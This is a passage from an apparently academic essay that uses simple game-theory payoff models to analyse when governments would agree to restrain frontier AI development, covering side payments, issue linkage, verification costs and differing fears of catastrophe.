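Other governments have similar conflicts. China's economic planners and its internet regulator were at odds over the chatbot rules, and within the EU, France and Ireland are at odds over American cloud companies. A single payoff for "China" or "the EU" therefore summarizes an internal struggle, and it can change when a different ministry prevails. Foreign negotiators also need to know whether the officials they are dealing with can commit the rest of that government to an agreement.

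### Why one choice cannot reveal several weights

Behaviour is better evidence than documents, but an observer sees only what a government chooses and has to infer what it wants. The political scientist Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, distinguishes preferences from strategies much as Moravcsik does.

Suppose a government assigns weights to growth, sovereignty and relative position, and a subsidy for domestic chips costs 12 points and adds two units of each. The benefit is twice the sum of the weights, so the government will fund the subsidy if the weights add up to more than 6. A government that cares only about growth, with a weight of 7, would fund it. So would one that gives the same weight to relative position alone, or one that gives each interest a weight of 3. An observer therefore can't tell from the subsidy which of these sets of weights the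 government has.

We learn more from a choice that sets two interests against each other. Suppose the same government refuses foreign chips, gaining two units of sovereignty but losing three units of position. The refusal makes sense only if 2s is greater than 3p, so sovereignty must weigh more than one and a half times as much as position. The government therefore can't care only about position, but we still can't tell how much it values growth.

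Even this result depends on what the government believes. A government that doesn't value sovereignty at all might still refuse the chips if it thinks that doing so will strengthen its own industry enough to eventually improve its position by one unit. China's import limits are therefore strong evidence of a sacrifice now, but weaker evidence of what Beijing ultimately wants.

Safety agreements raise the same difficulty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments will give less weight to sovereignty in treaty negotiations the more strongly they believe in large-scale AI risk. Its example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that feared nuclear weapons let international inspectors into their facilities. If this assumption is right, a government that refuses inspectors may value its sovereignty highly or may doubt the danger. Better evidence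 of the danger could persuade a government that doubts it, but might not persuade one that accepts the risk and still refuses inspectors.

Surveys can separate preferences that are combined in real decisions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares public support for different combinations of aims, authorities and levels of government. Respondents in China, the United States and two European countries all preferred a combination of safety, government authority and international collaboration. Their least preferred combination was innovation led by private companies within one country. But these results only show what the public wants, and we can't expect governments to answer the same questions candidly.

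### Are growth and sovereignty only sources of power?

Realists would say that the interests in these cases are only means to power. A rich country can afford more data centres and weapons, and a country with its own technology is harder to blackmail. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likewise suggests that nations may seek control of their AI because they expect it to improve their economies, competitive advantage and overall power. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner's advantage already reflects how fast a victory turns into military strength and how far its benefits spill over to the loser, so adding separate terms for growth and sovereignty could count the same thing twice.

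*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) offers some support, based on a comparison of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Wang finds that the more sharply a country's elites perceive competition over AI, the more the state invests in its own capacity. But Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacity, so the comparison can't show whether other countries did so without perceiving any rivalry. Wang also argues that elites respond to competition when they see it as a challenge or opportunity for regime security, economic advantage or power. If so, rivalry matters partly because of the other interests, which reverses the realist argument.

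Historians have had a similar dispute about the mercantilists, the writers and officials who shaped European trade policy in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Many scholars believed that mercantilists valued wealth only as a means to power. The economist Jacob Viner disagreed. He argued in *Power versus Plenty as Objectives of Foreign Policy* (1948) that they wanted both wealth and power for their own sake and saw each as a means to the other. Governments may well view the wealth and power they seek from AI in the same way.

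We can test whether a government wants growth only as a means to power by asking whether it still wants growth when its competitors gain too. The EU's delay to the AI Act suggests that the EU does, because it accepted that the delay would help not only European manufacturers and banks but also the American companies that sell hiring and credit software in Europe.

The corresponding question for sovereignty is whether a government wants independence from a country that isn't its rival, even if that means less capable AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* argues that no state can maximise domestic control, access to the best foreign AI and consistent policies at once. The EU's cloud proposal would give up some capability to reduce dependence on an ally. South Korea, another American ally, announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025. According to Chatham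 House, the country's lead strategist wants freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race.

In the two-interest model, power means a state's position relative to its rivals. A ministry that pays more for a European cloud to be less dependent on an ally doesn't move ahead of any rival. A realist can reply that this independence is also power, which is true if power means being able to act as one wishes. But if "power" covers everything a government might want, the theory fits every possible choice and can no longer predict which agreements a government would accept.

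Even the rivalry between Washington and Beijing may be less about gaining on each other than it seems. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that Washington defines leadership by computing scale, market value and the performance of its best models, while Beijing defines it by how deeply AI has spread through public services and industry. If so, each could succeed by its own measure without the other failing.

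The warning about double counting still holds. Some of the value of growth and sovereignty comes from the advantage they give over a rival, and the model already includes that part. An analyst should add only the value that would remain if the rival gained just as much.

### Is losing office the catastrophe?

The other way to save the two-interest model is to classify regime security as protection from catastrophe. A ruling party may fear losing power as much as any technological disaster. This classification is not far-fetched, since Chatham House lists China's concern with regime stability under national security. Roussel and colleagues raise a related point about the United States, where the party in office has to win the next election and may favour short-term policies that harm the country in the long run, but they leave such domestic contests out of their model.

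The two dangers create different incentives in a game, though. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both states, and a joint pause reduces that risk for both. The fall of a government mainly harms its own leaders, and its rival may welcome it. A pause could also make that fall more likely, for example by slowing the economy or by bringing in foreign inspectors whom the public sees as a humiliation. A model that counted both dangers as catastrophe would predict that a government terrified of losing power would be eager to pause, when it might have the most reason to refuse.

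Where a government places its safeguards helps show whether it mainly fears losing control of AI or mainly fears its own citizens. The first fear would lead it to watch the laboratories where the most capable systems first appear, and the second to watch what the public can read. China's binding chatbot rules fit a fear of citizens, because they exempt internal research and require public services to be tested for political content.

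Chinese leaders could still come to believe that a runaway AI system might bring down the party, which would make regime security a reason to test models inside laboratories. The warnings about loss of control in version 3.0 of China's safety framework may be a step in that direction, but the framework is only guidance.

### Cheap talk and company interests

Skeptics of official statements make a simpler objection, that every government praises growth, sovereignty and its allies and loses almost nothing by doing so. This objection is serious for the studies of national strategies, but much less so for the cases in which a government turned away chips or gave up sales.

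Talk of rivalry can also be a poor guide to what a government does. The American Action Plan promises to prevent adversaries from "free riding on our innovation and investment", yet the administration later approved H200 sales to China. Chinese officials' talk of self-reliance was a better guide, because their government went on to refuse the chips.

Statements aren't always free of consequences, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states can make their commitments credible, cites research on leaders who make public threats or promises. These leaders may lose support at home if they back down, so a promise made in front of voters can be more informative than one made in private. A vague promise, such as one of "guardrails", is less informative because nobody can tell when a leader has broken it.

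The last objection is that governments may be repeating what their companies want. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how thoroughly large AI companies adopted the language of national security when the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that dynamic technology and open markets best served America's "economic and national security interests". When companies and officials use the same words, we can't tell from the wording who persuaded whom. Larouche considers whether companies have captured American policy, but points out that companies hardly feature in the Action Plan, and that the government may instead mean to direct them.

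Decisions on which a government and its leading companies disagree are more revealing, and the cases contain several.

- Chinese technology companies wanted H200s, and Beijing refused most of them.
- Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and the White House dismissed the idea.
- European companies asked for a pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a delay only for the first.

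In the first two cases the government clearly overruled its companies. Companies seem to have had more success elsewhere, as when Baidu lobbied against China's draft chatbot rules and Nvidia lobbied for chip sales. Their influence varies between governments, and even between decisions by the same government.

The origin of a government's preferences matters less for predicting what it would sign today than for predicting how long those preferences will last. Moravcsik argued that states always act on behalf of some groups in society, and a powerful industry can block a treaty whether or not the minister privately likes it. But a company's influence can disappear quickly, and the preferences that depend on it may then change.

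## How the added interests change the estimated payoffs

A race model can represent political control, growth, sovereignty and alliances with one extra number. In the game below, two states each choose to advance or restrain. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. The game shows how strong the added interests would have to be to change a government's choice, and how that depends on its fear of catastrophe.

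### The game before the change

As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, W is the winner's advantage and C is the loss from a catastrophe. Let W be 1 and C be 6, so a catastrophe is six times as bad as winning is good. The chance of a catastrophe is p = 15% if both states advance and q = 10% if only one does. In the earlier formula, however, p was a state's chance of winning.

Each state then has four possible payoffs:

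- If both restrain, neither gains on the other and there is no catastrophe, so the payoff is 0.
- If both advance, neither gains on the other but both run the risk. The payoff is −pC, or −0.15 × 6 = −0.9.
- A state that advances alone wins but runs a smaller risk. The payoff is W − qC, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- A state that restrains alone loses and still runs that risk. The payoff is −W − qC, or −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

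These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by advancing, whether its rival restrains (0.4 against 0) or advances (−0.9 against −1.6), though both would prefer joint restraint to a race.

### Adding the other interests

The payoffs for both outcomes in which the state restrains now include a term, n, for the net value of restraint to the government's other interests. It equals what the government gains in political control and good relations with allies, minus the growth it loses and the burden of inspection. It uses the same scale as W, so an n of 0.4 means that these interests favour restraint by two-fifths of what winning is worth. It excludes anything a government values only because it helps against the rival, since W already covers that.

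Joint restraint now pays n, and restraining alone pays n − 1.6. Three comparisons determine what the state does.

1. If the rival restrains, the state gets n by restraining and 0.4 by advancing. It restrains if n is above 0.4.
2. If the rival advances, the state gets n − 1.6 by restraining and −0.9 by advancing. It restrains if n is above 0.7.
3. Joint restraint pays n and a joint race pays −0.9. If n is below −0.9, the state prefers the race.

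| Value of n | What the state does | Its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.9 | Advances, and prefers a race to joint restraint | Deadlock |
| −0.9 to 0.4 | Advances, but would prefer joint restraint to a race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Does whatever it expects the rival to do | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.7 | Restrains whatever the rival does | No dilemma |

With these numbers, a government that starts at zero becomes a possible partner in an agreement based on trust if it gains 0.4, but ends up in deadlock only if it loses 0.9. Moderate losses of growth or sovereignty therefore don't change its behaviour in this game, though they do increase the gain needed to win it over.

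In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Kenneth Oye (1985) advised analysts of a conflict to consider deadlock, in which the two sides have no common interest, before asking why they failed to realize one. Outsiders struggle to tell deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma because a government advances in both situations. The situations differ only in that a government in a prisoner's dilemma would accept an enforceable agreement, while one in deadlock would refuse it.

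Even a detailed description of a situation may not settle which game it is. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match AI risks to six standard games. The 604 risks that involved several actors fitted an average of about three games each. The instructions allowed several matches, which raised the average, but a different guess about the payoffs can still lead to a different game.

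Using a single n is a simplification. A state that restrains alone may lose more growth than one that restrains jointly, because investors can move their money to the rival. But it may avoid the burden of inspection, since no treaty exists. If the lost investment outweighs the avoided inspection, n is lower when the state restrains alone. Joint restraint is then still stable whenever n under joint restraint is above 0.4, but fewer governments would restrain whether or not the rival did.

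### One reluctant state is enough

Suppose a willing state has an n of 0.5 and a reluctant state has an n of −0.3. The willing state might already license AI services for political reasons, while the reluctant one might depend on AI investment for much of its growth.

| Outcome | Willing state | Reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Only the willing state advances | 0.4 | −1.9 |
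| Only the reluctant state advances | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Both advance | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The reluctant state advances regardless of what the willing state does. The willing state can predict this, so it advances too, which gives it −0.9 instead of the −1.1 it would get from holding back. Both states end up with −0.9. If both had held back, the willing state would have been better off by 1.4 and the reluctant state by 0.6.

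The willing state would have kept an agreement if it had trusted its rival to do the same, though an observer who saw only the race might conclude that both governments cared mostly about getting ahead. Better inspection alone wouldn't help, because the reluctant state would advance even if it were certain that the willing state was holding back.

### A payment that works and one that fails

The willing state could pay the reluctant state to show restraint. We assume for now that the payment costs the willing state exactly as much as it is worth to the reluctant one.

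If the willing state restrains, the reluctant state gets 0.4 by advancing and −0.3 by restraining, so the payment has to exceed 0.7. One example is a payment of 0.71 that the willing state owes whenever the reluctant state restrains, even if the willing state advances.

| Outcome | Willing state | Reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| Only the willing state advances | −0.31 | −1.19 |
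| Only the reluctant state advances | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Both advance | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Joint restraint is now stable because advancing alone would lower either state's payoff, from 0.41 to 0.40 for the reluctant state and from −0.21 to −0.31 for the willing one. Both states also do better under joint restraint than in the race.

The agreement depends on the rule about when the willing state owes the money. If that state could stop paying as soon as it advanced, it would get 0.4 instead of −0.21 by breaking the agreement, so it would break it. The reluctant state would foresee this and refuse to restrain. A smaller payment wouldn't solve the problem, because the willing state would keep its side only if the payment were below 0.1, and the reluctant state needs more than 0.7.

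Annual purchases of farm goods, for example, fail this test because a buyer who breaks the AI agreement can cancel next year's order. A deposit with a third party comes closer to passing. The willing state would pay in advance, and the third party would release the money once inspectors confirmed that the reluctant state had shown restraint. But a legislature would have to let a rival collect the money even if the legislature's own government had broken the agreement, and it is hard to imagine the US Congress voting for that.

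A payment of 0.71 also leaves the race possible, because both states still advance if each expects the other to. A payment above 1.0 removes this danger. It raises the reluctant state's total benefit from restraint above 0.7, so that state restrains whatever the other does. The willing state would still be better off than in the race at any payment up to 1.4.

This gives the reluctant state a reason to exaggerate its losses. It needs 0.71, but if it could convince the willing state that n was −0.9, it could ask for 1.31. Complaints about growth and sovereignty during negotiations are therefore poor evidence of the value of n.

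A payment can move a government out of deadlock. A government with an n of −0.95 prefers a race to an unpaid agreement, but would show restraint if paid slightly more than 1.35, which the willing state could barely afford.

### Trading one issue for another

Governments seldom pay each other cash for restraint, but they often trade concessions on different subjects, which political scientists call issue linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the highly publicized linkage proposals at the time looked like attempts by strong countries to use their power on one issue to win on another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they argued that linking issues can also benefit both sides and so make agreements possible that would otherwise fail.

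The gain comes from the two states valuing the same concession differently. Suppose the willing state can make a trade concession that is worth 0.8 to the reluctant state but lowers its own payoff by only 0.05. The reluctant state now gets 0.5 from joint restraint, more than the 0.4 it would get by advancing. The willing state gets 0.45. If it breaks the agreement and withdraws the concession, it gets 0.4, so it has no reason to break it. If the giver's loss is small enough, a concession solves the problem that made the cash payment fail, and doesn't need a third party to hold a deposit.

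It is hard to find a concession that China would value and the United States could easily make. China turned away most of the American chips it was offered in 2026, and the United States could easily promise not to cut off existing supplies only if it didn't value being able to threaten a cutoff.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) showed that adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, but can also shrink or destroy it. For example, if the willing state's negotiators attached a demand that lowered the package's value to the reluctant state by 0.2, to 0.6, that state would get less than the 0.7 it needs and the agreement would fail. A human rights clause or a territorial dispute could block an AI treaty in this way even if both governments wanted the treaty.

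Linking AI to another issue also puts cooperation on that issue at risk. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) study when countries would vote to link two negotiations. They point out that linkage may bring more countries into an agreement on a public good, such as a clean environment, while reducing cooperation on the economic issue tied to it. The American and Chinese trade negotiators who also handle AI face the same choice about whether to link issues. If they made tariff cuts depend on an AI limit, a dispute over a data centre could end the trade truce.

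Whether linkage makes agreements easier to enforce depends on how the issues are related. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* distinguishes three cases. If the issues are separate, the threat of losing a trade agreement that both sides badly want may be more than enough to enforce that agreement, and the excess can help enforce an AI limit. If the issues are substitutes, so that losing both hurts more than the sum of the two losses, linkage increases the total penalty. If they are complements, so that losing one makes the other less valuable, linkage weakens enforcement. AI chips and AI safety may well be complements, since a government that had lost its chip supply would gain less from a limit on using chips.

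Negotiation gets harder as the number of participants grows, a point Vaaßen credits to Tollison and Willett. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests building an agreement around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. If AI development spreads to more countries, an agreement will have to satisfy more governments, each of which may want a different concession.

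### How the type of limit changes n

A government's n for "restraint" depends on what an agreement limits and how others check compliance. The table gives invented numbers for a government that licenses chatbots for political reasons, wants growth and distrusts foreign inspectors.

| Limit | Growth | Political control | Sovereignty | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before public release | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
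| Cap on frontier training, checked from outside | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| The same cap with foreign inspectors on site | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Whether this government would support an AI safety agreement depends on the terms. With the rest of the game unchanged, it would join an agreement on release tests if it trusted its rival. It would need a payment to accept the cap, and it would prefer a race to a cap with inspectors.

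Release tests would also change other payoffs, because they leave laboratories free to train and use dangerous systems internally. If a 5% risk remained when both states kept the rule, the payoff from joint restraint would fall by 0.3, and the government would need an n above 0.7 to take part. But a state that can still train models also gives up less of its position. If that lowered W from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.2. So a weak limit may be easy to agree on because it does little about the danger.

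How much a cap would reduce growth depends on its details. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that a cap on the computing power used for training wouldn't stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms, so some of the growth from better AI would continue.

For a partner of the United States, n also depends on whether Washington supports or opposes a cap. If American support added 0.5 to the partner's n and American opposition subtracted 0.5, a switch from opposition to support would raise n by 1, for example from −0.3 to 0.7.

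The rules for leaving an agreement also affect sovereignty. A government's view of AI may change within months, so it will want to be able to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. With that much warning, members could stay ahead of an outside country that had suddenly acquired enough chips. The paper also considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the cap, but warns that governments may see this as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

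Inspection offers the most room for improving n through design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done. Such chips could reduce the need for foreigners to search a country's data centres, but they would require more oversight where the chips are made. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, background checks for staff, representatives of each bloc on site, and detailed tests of perhaps one device in every 1,000. At that rate, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching someone who slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production.

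Much of that burden would fall on the places that manufacture chips, and only some of it on the two governments that signed the main agreement. The design of the processor also raises a sovereignty problem, because a bloc that built it alone could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other bloc's chips. China has been trying to escape that kind of dependence. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting two processors, one from each bloc, and having the device lock down if their results don't match. They guess that this might raise the extra cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. A government that cared a lot about sovereignty would find that cheap.

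### Which agreement to choose

Even when both states want an agreement, they can disagree about which one. In the example with payments, any amount between 0.7 and 1.4 leaves both states better off than the race.

| Payment | Willing state | Reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.21 | 0.41 |
| 1.05 | −0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1.39 | −0.89 | 1.09 |
| No agreement | −0.9 | −0.9 |

From each of the first three rows to the next, the reluctant state gains exactly what the willing state loses. Such outcomes lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no one can do better without someone else doing worse.

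Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that in most international disputes over radio, satellites and telephone networks, governments agreed on which outcomes to avoid but not on which they liked best, and relative power usually decided the matter. Where power was very unequal and governments disagreed on principles, as with radio broadcasting and satellite images, they agreed on no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where states needed each other's cooperation, as with the allocation of radio frequencies, they created rules, but their content followed the distribution of power. New technologies changed that distribution and reopened old disputes.

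AI could produce the same kind of quarrel. A common ceiling on training would let China draw level with the United States, while a freeze at each country's present level would preserve the American lead. Either agreement might prevent a catastrophe, and both governments might prefer either one to a race. But each government would hold out for the version that suited it, and that alone could make the talks fail. If AI changes the balance of power as quickly as its developers expect, the loser of the first negotiation may soon demand another.

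Unlike with AI, countries in Krasner's cases, such as satellite images, did not risk a disaster if they failed to agree. With AI, they have to solve two problems at once: how to keep each other from cheating and how to divide the benefits. The added interests make the division harder because there is more to divide.

A table with two choices leaves out most of this. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* criticizes analyses that treat cooperation as yes-or-no, because they distract from who gets what and from agreements that fail to achieve all the possible gains. The two-state game is useful for determining whether any agreement is possible, but much less useful for predicting its terms.

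### The same test on a model of verification

The thresholds above come from invented numbers, so it helps to try the same change on someone else's model. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan asks when two countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan's numbers are also illustrative, but they come from a more detailed account of development costs, control and risk.

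| Outcome for one state | Gan's payoff | Payoff in the game above, with n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It advances alone | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Both restrain | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| It restrains alone | 0.6 | −1.6 |

Both columns describe a prisoner's dilemma. Adding n to Gan's payoffs for the two outcomes in which a state restrains gives the same kinds of thresholds as before, but in the opposite order. Restraint is the state's better choice only if n is above 0.7 when the rival also restrains (3.2 − 2.5), or above 0.4 when the rival advances (1.0 − 0.6). If n is below −1.5 (1.0 − 2.5), the game becomes a deadlock, in which the state prefers mutual advance to mutual restraint.

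Between 0.4 and 0.7, a state in Gan's model advances if its rival restrains and restrains if its rival advances. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

The order changes because the second country to race adds more risk in Gan's example than in the game above. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% when neither country advances, 20% when one does and 40% when both do, so the second country adds 20 percentage points. In the game above it adds only 5, which gives a state whose rival is already racing less reason to hold back. Gan's example would also be a stag hunt if the risk when both advance were below 30%.

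Proof that a rival is restraining itself is enough to secure an agreement in a stag hunt, but in chicken it gives a government a reason to advance. Repeating the game may not help either. Oye notes that in repeated chicken a driver may refuse to swerve now to make the other swerve in future, though a firm policy of answering like with like can counter this. Whether a moderate preference for restraint makes a government a good partner or a stubborn one depends on how much more dangerous it is for two governments to race than for one, a technical question that nobody can answer yet.

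Gan mainly examines the cost of monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only while its payoff from the agreement exceeds its payoff from a race, and the difference is 1.5. At Gan's assumed cost, that pays for enough monitoring to catch a cheating country at most 0.056 times a month. Deterring cheating at the start of the pause requires a rate of 0.032, so an agreement is possible.

If one of the countries has an n of −0.3, it gains only 1.2 from the agreement, so it will pay for at most 0.044 discoveries a month. Cheating also becomes more tempting, and deterring the country takes 0.051 discoveries a month, so no agreement is possible, even on the first day. Any n below about −0.24 rules one out. The size of that threshold is only 6% of the value that Gan assigns to strategic control, which suggests that small losses of growth or sovereignty could matter a great deal once countries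 have to pay for verification. Gan admits that no evidence guides the choice of the value for strategic control.

In Gan's model, a positive n can make an agreement last longer. Agreements get harder to keep over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that cheated after two years would need less than six. Countries therefore need more monitoring to detect a cheat in time. With no added interests, the agreement becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If both countries had an n of 0.3, it would last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a cheat to catch up.

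Once n exceeds 0.4, however, it undermines Gan's agreement, which relies on each country's threat to restart its own programme if it discovers cheating. A government that benefits enough from restraint for other reasons would rather stay paused than carry out that threat. Its rival can then cheat without provoking a restart, and no amount of monitoring will deter it.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the damage to security from letting a rival look inside. A government that feared espionage would therefore have a lower n than one based on those resources alone.

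### If the catastrophe is bad enough

One objection is that the added interests don't matter if advanced AI could kill everyone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, and a state that does so should not refuse a pause to protect its growth rate.

This holds in the game when C is large enough. With C at 30 and n at 0, joint restraint still yields 0, a joint race yields −4.5, advancing alone yields −2 and restraining alone yields −4. Restraint is now better whatever the rival does. It would be better even for the reluctant state, whose n is −0.3, and that state would no longer need a payment.

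| C | Restrains if the rival does, for n above | Restrains in any case, for n above | Deadlock, for n below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| 30 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The added interests matter most to governments that rate the danger as low or moderate. At a C of 2, lost growth worth a third of the winner's advantage is enough to cause deadlock, while at a C of 30 such a loss changes very little.

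But a government can believe that a catastrophe would be terrible and still count it as a moderate danger, because the payoffs depend on the catastrophe's cost multiplied by its probability. If a government sets C at 30 but thinks that a joint race carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, and lowers the risk of a single racer in proportion, its thresholds are the same as in the row for a C of 2. Officials who call AI an existential threat may be describing the size of the disaster, not its likelihood.

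The behaviour of the governments in the cases suggests that they don't yet see the danger as overwhelming. A government with a C of 30 and an n of 0 would stop its own frontier development without waiting for a treaty, and none of them has stopped. They may think the danger is small or far off, or their other interests may weigh so heavily against restraint (an n below −0.5) that they would stop only if a rival stopped too.

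One government may also be more afraid than the other. Suppose one sets C at 30 and its rival sets it at 6, and n is 0 for both. The frightened government restrains itself whatever its rival does. The calm one advances, because doing so gives it 0.4 instead of 0. This leaves the frightened government with −4, the worst result in these examples except for a joint race at the same C. It would be willing to pay its rival slightly more than 0.4 to hold back. Such a payment would also be easy to enforce, since the frightened government would only hurt itself by withholding the money.

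*The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible for sanctions or a ban on chip sales, which don't make AI more dangerous, but less plausible for a threat to resume the race. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the agreement game with those from the paper's own scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheat go ahead than start racing too. Its threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and by the eleventh month monitoring costs too much. A government frightened enough to want an agreement will therefore need a way to punish cheating that doesn't make catastrophe more likely.
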